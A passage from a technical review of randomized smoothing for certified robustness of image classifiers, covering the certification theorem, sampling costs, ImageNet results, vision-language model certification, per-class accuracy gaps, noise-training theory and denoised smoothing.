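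This is consistent with the drift that Kang and colleagues measured. They compared whole sets of probabilities, while the predicted class depends only on which probability is highest. For every noisy image, a network with ten classes could assign 11% to the same class and about 9.9% to each of the others. It would always predict that class, even though its probabilities were almost equal.

A result for handwritten digits also suggests that class frequencies in the training data don't determine which class a classifier assigns to noise. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019), neither of two digit classifiers labelled any pure-noise pattern as "1", even though it is the most common digit in the MNIST training set.

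The baseline results of Salman and colleagues provide indirect evidence about the effect of Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, the vote was correct for only 10% of images, but 7% of all images were correct with a certified radius of at least 0.25. Certifying that radius requires one class to receive at least 84% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.25, and at least 60% at σ = 1, the strongest noise tested. So for most correctly classified images, the noisy copies were not spread evenly over the ten classes. A network that assigned nearly all noisy images to the same class would produce this pattern, because each class contains one tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images.

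Training on noisy images can prevent the collapse, but the benefit may not extend to other types of noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on uniform noise and another on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The first network outperformed people on uniform noise. But each network was close to chance on the other type, although the two types look similar to people. Even networks trained on every distortion in the study except one of these two reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on the omitted type, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it.

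## Randomized smoothing: a guarantee for the majority vote of any classifier

The guarantees above depend on the shape of the boundary or the slope of the scores, which are rarely known for an ordinary network. *Randomized smoothing* avoids this problem by returning the majority vote g(x) instead of the single prediction f(x). The vote's certified radius depends only on the noise level and the share of noisy copies assigned to each class. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first such guarantee, using tools from differential privacy. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues derived the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

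### The theorem and its proof

Suppose f assigns noisy copies of x to class A with probability at least p_A, and to each other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A is larger than p_B. Then g(x + δ) = A for every change δ shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A. Writing p for p_A, the radius simplifies to

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For example, if 84% of noisy copies go to the winning class at σ = 0.5, no change shorter than about 0.5 can alter the vote.

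In the two-class case, let δ be a fixed change to the input x, and let W be the set of inputs that f assigns to the winning class. A noisy copy of x lands in W with probability p. The proof finds the lowest possible probability that a noisy copy of x + δ lands in W.

1. At any point z, divide the density of the noise around x + δ by the density of the noise around x. The ratio is exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²), which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and increases in that direction.
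2. Let S be the half-space of all points that lie at most σΦ⁻¹(p) beyond x in the direction of δ. The noise component along δ is normal with standard deviation σ, so a noisy copy of x lands in S with probability p, the same as for W.
3. Around x, the part of W outside S is therefore exactly as probable as the part of S outside W. But the density ratio is higher everywhere outside S than inside it. Moving the centre to x + δ therefore favours the part of W outside S, and W is at least as probable as S around the new centre.
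4. The worst case is thus W = S, a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Moving the centre by δ brings it ‖δ‖ closer to that boundary, so the winning class keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
5. This share is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

Step 3 is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test between two hypotheses.

With more than two classes, the same argument shows that any other class with share p_B at x has a share of at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ) at x + δ. The general formula gives the distance at which this upper limit meets the lower limit for class A. For example, if the true shares are 40%, 30% and 30%, the certified radius is 0.14σ.

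### Why the theorem needs no margin assumption

The proof uses only the shape of the noise distribution and the probability of W, so W could be a half-space, a ball or millions of scattered fragments. When the centre of the noise moves slightly, the old and new distributions still mostly overlap, so no vote share can change abruptly.

Cohen and colleagues also point to a more general result that connects the theorem to Lipschitz bounds. For any class, Φ⁻¹ of its vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, even when the base classifier has no useful Lipschitz constant. If g uses these values as its scores, the score margin is m = Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), and its Lipschitz constant L is at most 2/σ. With L set to 2/σ, the bound m/L equals R.

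The theorem requires f and the noise distribution to stay the same as the input moves, and every noisy copy to be counted. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines systems that discard some copies, such as those with low confidence, and calculate vote shares from the rest. In its one-dimensional example, σ is 1, and the system assigns copies below −1 to class 0 and copies above 1 to class 1, and discards the rest. At the input −0.1, class 0 receives 57.6% of the remaining votes. Putting this share into the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the majority changes at 0, only 0.1 away.

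The formula fails because the share of discarded copies changes as the input moves. Counting the discarded copies in the total fixes this. Class 0 then has 18.4% of all copies and class 1 has 13.6%, and the general formula gives a radius of 0.1, the exact distance at which the vote changes. Khilji and colleagues also proved that the shortcut is safe if the retained inputs form a convex set. In a publicly released system with a confidence filter, they found that the vote changed within the incorrectly calculated radii.

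### In what sense the radius is tight

No one can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because for every change longer than R, some classifier has the same shares at x but a different vote after the change. With two classes, the half-space classifier from the proof is an example.

If f is a linear classifier with two classes, the radius is also the true distance to its boundary. The flat-boundary formula gives p = Φ(r/σ), and therefore

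R = σΦ⁻¹(Φ(r/σ)) = r.

In the red and blue example, r is 1.6. Red's share is 94.5% at σ = 1 and 78.8% at σ = 2, and both give R = 1.6. Ford and colleagues use the same formula to predict distance, but their prediction relies on the boundary being nearly flat. The guarantee for the vote holds for a boundary of any shape.

For other classifiers, the vote can be far more stable than the certificate shows. Cohen and colleagues describe a one-dimensional classifier that assigns one class to a short interval around x and another class to everything else. If the interval extends 0.61σ to either side, 46% of noisy copies of x land inside it and 54% land outside. The outer class wins the vote at x, and it wins everywhere else too, because noisy copies of points farther from x are less likely to land in the interval. Yet the certified radius is only 0.1σ. Certifying a larger radius would require information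 beyond the vote shares.

### Estimating the radius by sampling

The exact vote shares of a neural network are unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimate the radius as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Calculate the exact binomial lower bound on the candidate's true vote share, with an error probability of 0.1%.
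4. If the bound is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound).

The procedure treats all remaining votes as if they belonged to one runner-up. This assumption never invalidates the guarantee, and it usually reduces the certified radius only slightly, since Cohen and colleagues found that most of these votes tended to go to a single class. But the procedure abstains whenever the winner has less than half of the votes, even though the general formula could certify a small radius.

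Suppose the classifier assigns 99,000 of the 100,000 noisy copies to the candidate class at σ = 0.5. The lower bound on the candidate's true share is 98.90%, and Φ⁻¹(0.9890) is 2.29, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.145. A true share of exactly 99% would give 1.16, so sampling error reduces the radius by less than 2%.

If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 99.993% and the radius is 3.81σ. This is the largest radius the procedure can return, even if f assigns every possible input to the same class. At σ = 0.5, the limit is 1.91.

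The same calculation for other sample sizes gives:

| Noisy copies | Radius if all agree | Radius if 99% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1.35σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.98σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.21σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 2.29σ |

Increasing the number of noisy copies from 10,000 to 100,000 adds 0.61σ to the certified radius when the vote is unanimous, but only 0.08σ when 1% of copies disagree. Very large samples therefore help mainly when the vote is almost unanimous.

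### What the certificate guarantees

If the procedure returns class A and radius R, it certifies that g(x + δ) = A for every change δ shorter than R. For any fixed input, the probability of returning a false certificate is at most 0.1% over the random draws of noise.

The certificate covers only the majority vote, not the base classifier's individual predictions. The base classifier's clean prediction can change within the radius or differ from the vote at x itself. Near the edge of the radius, the winning class may have barely more than half of the votes, so a single noisy prediction could differ from the vote almost half the time.

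The certificate also doesn't show that the vote is correct. In the earlier table of cat photographs, the classifier labeled nine of ten noisy copies of image 2 "dog". If the true share is 90%, the vote for "dog" has a certified radius of 1.28σ, and every image within that distance of image 2 gets the same wrong class.

A deployed system has to estimate the vote by sampling, which creates another weakness. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can't change the winner of the exact vote, but may be able to bring two classes close to a tie. A system that returns a class only when the winner is statistically clear will then often abstain. On unaltered ImageNet images at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstained on 12% of images when it sampled 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1% when it sampled 10,000.

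In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) consider even a 0.1% error probability too high for applications that need absolute guarantees. They use networks with a small Lipschitz constant, whose certificates involve no sampling. But such guarantees have so far come with lower accuracy. Their largest network has a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, while smoothing a noise-trained ResNet-50 gives 56.1% at that radius.

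### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks on 500 ImageNet images. They had to train the networks with noise because an ordinary ResNet-50's vote collapses under strong noise. At the time, no other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet images.

Two studies from 2025 reached much higher certified accuracy. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) trains a single network, rRCM, to give consistent outputs for clean and noisy versions of an image. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, put a denoiser in front of a transformer and fine-tuned the transformer on images that the denoiser had restored badly. The certified accuracies are:

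| Certified radius | ResNet-50, 2019 | Noise level σ for ResNet-50 | rRCM-B-Deep, January 2025 | Denoiser and transformer, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 0.25 | 64.0% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.5 | 51.2% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 0.5 | 40.0% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 1.0 | 32.6% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 15% | 1.0 | 25.0% | 38% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 1.0 | not reported | 29% |

A change of length 1 can alter one pixel by 255 brightness steps or 1,000 pixels by about 8 steps each. In the 2019 results, certifying larger radii required more noise, which made the vote less accurate. The vote was correct for 67% of images at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

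The 2019 paper's summary table lists σ = 0.5 for the 19% result at radius 2. This must be a mistake, because the procedure can't certify a radius above 1.91 at that noise level. The detailed results in the appendix give the same 19% at σ = 1.

All three studies use the same theorem, so the gains come from base classifiers that classify noisy images more consistently. With 10,000 copies and σ = 1, certifying a radius of 3 requires at least 9,997 votes for the winning class. In Hedayatnia and colleagues' test, the correct class received at least that many votes on 29% of images. They tested only 100 images, so their percentages have standard errors of 4 to 5 points.

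### The cost of sampling

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that, at that rate, certifying the 50,000 images of the standard ImageNet test would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

Certification time varies widely among later systems. The rRCM study measured it on a single A800 GPU. A method that puts a diffusion denoiser in front of a classifier took almost 4 minutes per image for 10,000 noisy copies, and a more elaborate version took 52 minutes. The smaller rRCM-B took 6 seconds for 10,000 copies and reached 62.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Using 100,000 copies took 53 seconds and raised the accuracy to 63.0%.

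Some methods reduce the computation without weakening the guarantee, for example by stopping the sampling once the radius is clear enough or by drawing fewer noisy copies for easy inputs. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the sampling with an analytic approximation and report a nearly tenfold reduction in computation.

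### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and writes an answer. Two answers rarely match word for word, so counting identical answers would not give a useful vote. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, add a second model that sorts the answers into classes. The classes can be "harmful" and "harmless", a fixed list of robot actions, or groups of answers with the same meaning. The method adds noise to the image, keeps the prompt fixed and counts votes as before.

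The judge can make mistakes. Suppose there are two classes and the judge errs with probability ε in either direction. If the true share of harmless answers is p, the judge labels a share of

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

as harmless, so p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). When q is above one half and ε is below one half, p is at least as large as q. One can therefore use a lower bound on q to calculate a valid radius without knowing ε.

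This result depends on the judge being equally likely to mislabel harmful and harmless answers. Suppose the judge misses 20% of harmful answers but never mislabels a harmless one. If 45% of answers are harmless, the judge labels 56% as harmless, and the procedure certifies the wrong class. Without that symmetry, the theorem still applies to the model and judge together, but it covers only the judge's verdict.

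Seferis and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, an open-weight model, with σ = 0.5. They used harmful requests from earlier research in which altered images had made models comply instead of refusing. With 100 noisy copies, the average certified radius was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 copies and 50% of the radius with 10,000. Almost unanimous votes would produce similar ratios, since the limits in the sampling table give 61% and 47%.

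On four A100 GPUs, certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000. With 80 to 100 copies instead of 10,000, certified accuracy was only about 15% lower, but the radius was half as large. The researchers describe the loss from using far fewer copies as minimal, which is fair for certified accuracy but not for the radius.

A valid certificate for "harmless" doesn't make every answer harmless. If 84% of noisy copies produce harmless answers, the majority vote is "harmless" with a certified radius of about 0.5, but a user who receives the answer to one noisy copy has a 16% chance of getting a harmful one. The certificate also covers only changes to the image, so an attacker can still rewrite the prompt.

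### Cheaper certificates with weaker guarantees

Two methods from 2026 avoid most of the sampling by giving up the guarantee for each input. Park and colleagues train a copy of the base classifier to predict the vote shares directly from the clean image. On a separate set of images, they compare its predictions with lower bounds obtained by sampling and choose an allowance that covers nearly all the overestimates. For a new image, they subtract this allowance from the predicted share and calculate the radius as usual.

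Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the accuracy from ordinary sampling, while one pass through the trained copy replaced up to 10,000 noisy evaluations. The method saves computation overall only after about 100,000 images, because preparing the training data also requires sampling.

The radius is valid with a chosen probability over new images from the same distribution as the calibration images. For a particular image it may be wrong, and repeating the calculation would give the same wrong radius. The probability doesn't apply to an image that an attacker has already altered, because that image doesn't come from the same distribution. The certificate covers the majority vote, but the system returns the trained copy's prediction. When the certified radius is positive, the two agree at the original image with the chosen probability, but the copy's prediction can change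 at a nearby image.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, propose *proxy certificates*, which do allow for inputs that an attacker has already altered. The main version works as follows:

1. Choose a radius and run the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images.
2. For each of these images, draw one more noisy copy and record the base classifier's confidence in the winning class.
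3. Set a confidence threshold that few of the uncertified images pass.
4. For a new image, find the class with a vote over 50 noisy copies, then approve it if the confidence on one more copy exceeds the threshold.

A false approval occurs when the system approves an altered image whose vote differs from the original's. The method keeps the average rate of false approvals at or below a chosen limit, which is 5% in the experiments. To allow for alterations of length r, it applies the smoothing theorem to the approval decision. An alteration can raise an approval probability of q to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ), so the method must set the threshold to meet a stricter limit of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ) on unaltered images.

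The stricter limit explains why the method works best at small radii. For a noise-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the results were:

| Radius | Limit during calibration | Certified accuracy, full smoothing | Correct and approved by proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 53.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 47.6% | 28.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | 41.1% | none |

At radius 0.75, the calibration set is too small. The method always counts one extra false approval as a precaution, and with 500 images this alone is 0.2%, which is above the limit.

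The proxy needs 51 passes through the network per image, compared with 2,000 for full smoothing in this experiment. A fallback version runs the full certificate on images that the proxy rejects. At radius 0.14, this version approved slightly more images than full smoothing and was 2.41 times faster, but its guarantee still holds only on average.

The 5% limit on false approvals is a share of all images, not just approved ones. At radius 0.14, the proxy approved 56% of images, so up to about 9% of its approvals could be false. These false approvals could also be concentrated in one class or type of image. The limit no longer holds if the original images come from a different distribution than the calibration set.

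Zargarbashi and colleagues also describe a version that needs only one pass in total and no smoothing certificates for calibration. It limits how often the system approves a single noisy prediction that differs from the prediction on the original image. Its guarantee therefore concerns the base classifier's own predictions instead of the majority vote, but it is also an average over images.

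## When the majority vote differs from the clean prediction

Even for an unaltered input, the majority vote can differ from the clean prediction when a class occupies a region that is small, narrow or surrounded by another class. This never happens with a single flat boundary.

### One interval, then two

Suppose inputs have a single coordinate. The base classifier f assigns class A to everything between −1 and 1, and class B to everything else. The share of noisy copies of x that fall in class A is

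Φ((1 − x)/σ) + Φ((1 + x)/σ) − 1,

and the vote returns A wherever this share is above one half:

| Noise level σ | Where the vote returns A | Share of the interval kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 to 1.00 | almost 100% |
| 1 | −0.93 to 0.93 | 93% |
| 1.2 | −0.80 to 0.80 | 80% |
| 1.4 | −0.48 to 0.48 | 48% |
| 1.5 | nowhere | 0% |

The region shrinks slowly at first and then quickly. It disappears at σ = 1/Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 1.48, when even a point at the centre of the interval has only half of its noisy copies stay inside.

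Now add a second interval of class A, also of length 2, to the right of the first. At σ = 1.5, where a single interval vanishes, the result depends on the gap between them:

| Gap between the intervals | Part of the first interval kept | Vote inside the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.79 to 1 | A |
| 2 | −0.30 to 0.93 | B |
| 4 | none | B |

With the narrow gap, many noisy copies that miss the first interval land in the second, which raises A's share at x = 0 from 49.5% to 64.4%. The vote also assigns the whole gap to A, so it differs from the clean prediction there too. This corrects f's mistake if inputs in the gap belong to A, but misclassifies them if they belong to B.

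### Which regions shrink in many dimensions

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, proved that voting shrinks two kinds of region. The first is a *bounded* region, which fits inside a ball of finite radius and may consist of several pieces. Let R be the radius of the smallest such ball, c the number of classes and d the number of dimensions. The region's enclosing ball gets smaller if

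σ > R√c/√(2(d − 1)),

and the region vanishes completely if

σ > R√c/√d.

The proof replaces the region with its enclosing ball, which can only increase the class's share of the votes. The share is highest at the ball's centre, where it equals the probability that the noise is shorter than R. If this maximum is below 1/c, the class can't win the vote anywhere. With two classes, the proof implies that any amount of noise shrinks the enclosing ball.

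"Shrinking" here means only that the region's outer limits move inward. The two intervals with a gap of 0.5 count as shrinking because their outer ends move from −1 and 3.5 to −0.79 and 3.29. But the total length assigned to A rises slightly, from 4 to 4.09, because the majority vote also assigns the gap to A.

For a ball of radius 1 and two classes, the noise level at which the region vanishes falls quickly with dimension:

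| Dimensions | Actual vanishing level | Level given by the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.651 | 0.816 |
| 50 | 0.141 | 0.200 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.018 | 0.026 |

In high dimensions, the region vanishes roughly when the typical noise length σ√d reaches its radius. This is also why almost all the noisy copies fell outside the ball of radius 5 discussed earlier. The number of classes then matters much less than the theorem suggests. With ten classes and 3,072 dimensions, the theorem gives a noise level of 0.057, but the true level is still about 0.018.

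Mohapatra and colleagues warn that, by this result, if a class's region lies within a ball of radius √d/2, nothing in the class can be certified at σ = 0.708 or above, whatever the dimension. A ball of that size can hold all valid images, which have pixel values from 0 to 1. For images, an exact calculation lowers the limit on σ to about 0.5. Yet in the researchers' own experiments with noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks, the vote at σ = 1 was still right for at least a fifth of the images in every class, so the regions of those networks must extend far beyond the set of valid images.

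The second kind of region, called *semi-bounded*, is infinite but fits inside a half-space without filling it. The main example is a cone. Zooming in or out leaves a cone unchanged, so its tip retreats by an amount proportional to σ, and the region never vanishes. With two classes, every cone narrower than a half-space shrinks. In 3,072 dimensions at σ = 0.1, the tip retreats by about 5.5 if the angle between the cone's axis and its side is 45°, and by about 1 if it is 80°. With more classes, the theorem applies only if this angle is below 76.7° for MNIST, 83.2° for CIFAR-10 and 75.2° for ImageNet.

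### Accuracy class by class

When one class's region shrinks, its neighbours gain territory, so voting could favour some classes over others. Mohapatra and colleagues measured the accuracy of the vote separately for each CIFAR-10 class. They tested an ordinary network and networks trained with the same noise level as the vote. The table gives the lowest and highest class accuracies:

| Noise level σ | Ordinary network | Noise-trained network |
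|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% to 96% | not reported |
| 0.12 | 0% to 100% | 67.8% to 93.4% |
| 0.25 | 0% to 72% | 55.4% to 89.2% |
| 0.5 | 0% to 98% | 42.4% to 81.9% |
| 1.0 | not reported | 20.8% to 72.8% |
| 3.0 | not reported | 1.2% to 41.0% |

At σ = 0.5, the ordinary network's majority vote misclassified every image in more than three-quarters of the classes. On ImageNet, accuracy at this noise level was also 0% for at least three-quarters of the classes.

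Stronger noise eventually reduced the noise-trained networks' certified robustness as well. The average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero, peaked at 0.51 at σ = 0.5 and then fell to 0.32. Among correctly classified images alone, the average kept growing, from 0.34 at σ = 0.12 to 1.80 at σ = 3.

"Cat" was the weakest class at both σ = 0.12 and σ = 1. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) reports the explanation that cat images lie mostly in bounded, convex regions, while ship images lie in regions that expand under voting. The paper calls the resulting gap a serious fairness issue. The explanation is plausible but untested, because Mohapatra and colleagues did not measure the shapes of the regions in a trained network.

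Voting also doesn't explain all of the gap. The ordinary network had an 18-point gap without noise, compared with about 26 points for the noise-trained network at σ = 0.12. "Cat" also had the lowest robustness score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models evaluated in *GF-Score* (2026). The 52-point gap at σ = 1 is better evidence that strong noise affects classes unequally.

### Why noise training doesn't always repair the gap

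Noise training optimizes a network to classify individual noisy copies, but the majority vote is correct for an input only if most of that input's copies are classified correctly. A classifier can therefore do well on individual copies and still get the vote wrong for many inputs.

Mohapatra and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional dataset. In a numerical version of it, half of all inputs belong to class A and lie at 0. Class B has 90% of its inputs at −1 and the other 10% at 19. Suppose the noise level is 20 for both training and voting:

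- **Without noise training**, the natural boundaries are halfway between the clusters, at −0.5 and 9.5. A's interval is too short for this much noise, so the vote returns B everywhere. It is right for all of class B and none of class A.
- **With noise training**, the best classifier for individual noisy copies assigns A to everything from about −38.5 to 16. The vote is then right for all of class A but only 10% of class B.

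Training with noise reverses the imbalance instead of removing it. Most of class B lies to the left of A, but its few distant inputs pull its average to +1, to the right of A. Once the noise blurs the clusters together, the best classifier treats B as the class on the right. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that, in layouts like this one, A's region grows in proportion to σ².

At σ = 0.5, training on 25 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image instead of one reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst classes from 38 to 29 percentage points, but using 50 copies increased it to 87. With 50 copies, the worst class had an accuracy of 0%, which might reflect a failed training run. At σ = 1, the gap was at least 45 points for every number of copies tested.

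Training with noise also limits which labels a classifier can fit. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) use a simplified model in which the prediction at each training point is a weighted vote of all the training labels. Each label's weight is the noise density at its distance from that point. Below a critical noise level, every point's own label outweighs the others combined, so the classifier can fit any labelling. Above that level, it cannot fit some labellings.

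In one example, nine points lie in a plane, only one of them is negative, and the noise is drawn uniformly from a disc. The points don't affect each other when the disc's radius is 1/8, but at a radius of 2, the majority vote at the negative point is positive because of three positive neighbours. With Gaussian noise, the majority vote can still produce any labelling of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images if all the images are more than 4.65σ apart.

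Researchers are still working on the class gap. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) derives an upper bound on the majority vote's error rate for its worst class and adds a training penalty based on how often the vote confuses each pair of classes.

### Pal and Sulam on when noise training helps

Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, asked whether noise training always makes the vote more accurate. They treat the noise level in training, σₜ, and the noise level in voting, σᵥ, as separate settings. With two classes, they study the

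excess risk = error rate of the noise-trained classifier's vote − error rate of the ordinary classifier's clean predictions.

Both error rates are measured on clean inputs against the true labels. Training with noise helps if some σₜ above zero gives a lower excess risk than σₜ = 0 at the same σᵥ.

Whether the majority vote differs from the clean prediction depends on the *interference distance*, which measures the gaps between separate regions of the same class. The lower interference distance is the smallest gap between any two of these regions, and the upper interference distance is the largest.

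**Regions far apart.** The first theorem uses noise drawn uniformly from a ball. The regions of class 1 are spheres, and every gap between them is larger than the radius of both the training noise and the voting noise. Under these conditions, any noise training increases the vote's error rate. The proof has three steps:

1. Training with noise shrinks each sphere, because noisy copies of points near its edge mix with the other class.
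2. Voting shrinks the already smaller sphere again.
3. The noise can't reach from one sphere to another, so no other sphere makes up for the loss.

The single interval from −1 to 1 behaves the same way under Gaussian noise. Voting alone at σᵥ = 1 narrows it to between −0.93 and 0.93. If training at σₜ = 1 has already narrowed it to that range, the same voting narrows it further, to between −0.84 and 0.84.

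Pal and Sulam also give an upper bound on the excess risk that holds for Gaussian noise and regions of any shape. It takes the radius of a ball inside each region and subtracts a distance that grows with both the training noise and the voting noise, so the bound is lowest without noise training. For images, however, the bound is too loose to be informative, because voting alone subtracts about σᵥ√d and no ball inside the set of valid images has a radius above 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the bound reaches 100% once σᵥ exceeds about 0.009.

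**Regions close together.** The second theorem proves that noise training helps in some, but not necessarily all, cases where the upper interference distance is small. In Pal and Sulam's one-dimensional example, inputs are spread evenly from −0.25 to 0.25. They belong to class 1, except for those in a gap of width 0.04 in the middle, which belong to class 0. Everything outside −0.25 to 0.25 also belongs to class 0. The voting noise is uniform with a total width of 0.93.

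Without noise training, class 1 covers a length of 0.46, which is less than half of 0.93, so the vote returns class 0 everywhere and is wrong for 92% of inputs. Suppose the classifier is instead trained with uniform noise of total width 0.1. At the centre of the gap, 60% of this noise reaches class 1, so the trained classifier assigns the whole gap to class 1. Class 1 then covers 0.5, just enough to win the vote throughout the range, and the vote is wrong only inside the gap, for 8% of inputs. If the gap is wider than 0.05, the training noise no longer fills it and the benefit disappears.

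### The assumption of a perfect learner

These results assume that training finds the best possible classifier for the data it receives. Without noise, this classifier predicts the more probable class at every point. Pal and Sulam calculate its score with noise at a given point by averaging the true class probabilities around that point, weighted by the noise density.

That formula is exact only if inputs are spread evenly through the space. Given a noisy input, some noise vectors are more likely than others because subtracting them leads back to regions where data are common, and the formula ignores this. The omission matters little in the one-dimensional example, where the data are uniform, but it can matter more for natural images, which occupy only a small part of the space of possible images.

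Two weaker assumptions can replace perfect learning. The first allows the learned score to differ from the ideal score by up to a fixed amount below 0.5 at every point. If the gaps are wider than twice the larger noise radius, more training noise still raises both the lowest and the highest error rates such a classifier could have.

The second allows any classifier and adds a term to the upper bound to account for the share of inputs on which that classifier disagrees with the ideal one. The argument for this term is flawed because two classifiers can agree on every clean input and still disagree on the noisy copies, which determine the vote.

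### Experiments with synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10

For the synthetic experiments, Pal and Sulam placed discs of radius 10 at random in a 100 × 100 square. They made 500 placement attempts per layout and rejected any disc that fell within a minimum gap of an existing one. The example layouts use gaps of 0, 10, 20 and 30. No amount of training noise reduced the vote's error rate when the discs were far apart, but it began to help when they were close together and the voting noise increased. These results support the theory on data designed to resemble the setting of its proofs.

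The image experiments used Gaussian noise, with both σₜ and σᵥ between 0 and 1:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Noisy copies per vote | 100 | 200 |
| Best training noise σₜ | always above 0 | always above 0 |
| Did the best σₜ have to equal σᵥ? | no | no |

The last row goes against the common practice of using the same noise level for training and voting. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (Hase et al., 2024) also treats the two levels as separate settings. But Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy was lower when the levels differed, in a test at σ = 0.5. Both results can be right, because Pal and Sulam measured the vote's ordinary error rate, while certified accuracy also depends on the size of the majority. With 4,000 test images, the standard error of an error rate can be as high as 0.8 percentage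 points, so the best σₜ on CIFAR-10 is uncertain if several levels perform almost equally well.

Pal and Sulam see the benefit of noise training on both datasets as a sign that real data have small interference distances. This is weak evidence, because networks trained without noise may classify noisy images badly simply because the images are unfamiliar, however the classes are arranged. The theory rules out this explanation by assuming that ordinary training produces the best classifier everywhere, including far from the training images.

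A stronger test would measure the gaps between regions of the same class and check whether they predict the benefit of noise training. Pal and Sulam did this only for synthetic data, and they note that it is still unclear how to efficiently determine the interference distance of real data.

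## Removing the noise before a frozen classifier

Training with noise can restore the majority vote's accuracy, but it changes the classifier. *Denoised smoothing* keeps the classifier unchanged and puts a second network, the denoiser, in front of it to remove noise from each noisy copy. Salman and colleagues developed the method for companies that don't want to maintain a second, robust version of a model, and for customers who can send images to a model but can't see inside it.

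### Why the certificate still holds

For an input x, the system works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to x.
2. Pass the noisy copy through the denoiser D.
3. Classify the result with the frozen classifier f.
4. Repeat with fresh noise and return the class with the most votes.

The smoothing theorem holds for any function that maps a noisy input to a class. The denoiser D followed by the classifier f is such a function, so the theorem applies unchanged with f(D(·)) as the new base classifier.

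The theorem's certificate remains valid even with a bad denoiser, but a bad denoiser lowers the vote shares, which shrinks the radii, or makes the vote wrong. The denoiser only has to remove noise that the system itself added at a known strength, not an attacker's changes. Earlier defences tried to remove an attacker's changes, and stronger attacks broke many of those defences.

The certificate covers only the combined system. The frozen classifier's own predictions are as easy to attack as before.

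### Reconstruction loss and stability loss

The usual way to train a denoiser is to minimize the *reconstruction loss*, the average of ‖D(x + ε) − x‖². This loss weights all pixels equally. Blurring a cat's whiskers affects few pixels and so raises the loss only slightly, even if the classifier relies on the whiskers.

Salman and colleagues also tried a *stability loss*, which compares classifications instead of pixels. It is the average of

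−ln(probability that f assigns to the class f(x) when shown D(x + ε)).

Suppose f classifies the clean image as "cat". The loss is 0.22 if f gives the denoised copy an 80% probability of "cat", and 2.30 if f gives it 10%. Training adjusts only the denoiser.

The target is f's prediction on the clean image, not the true label, so this loss needs no labelled images. It also trains the denoiser to preserve f's predictions even when they are wrong. If f classifies a clean image of a cat as a dog, the denoiser learns to produce an image that f also classifies as a dog.

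Training with the stability loss requires gradients through the classifier, which a customer with only query access can't compute. For that case, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser on substitute classifiers, 14 of them for CIFAR-10, then put it in front of the hidden classifier. They trained a separate denoiser for each noise level.

On CIFAR-10, the stability loss alone gave better results than the reconstruction loss, and better results than starting with reconstruction and switching to stability. On ImageNet, the researchers could afford only the combined version, which also beat reconstruction alone. The certified accuracies, using the best noise level for each radius, were:

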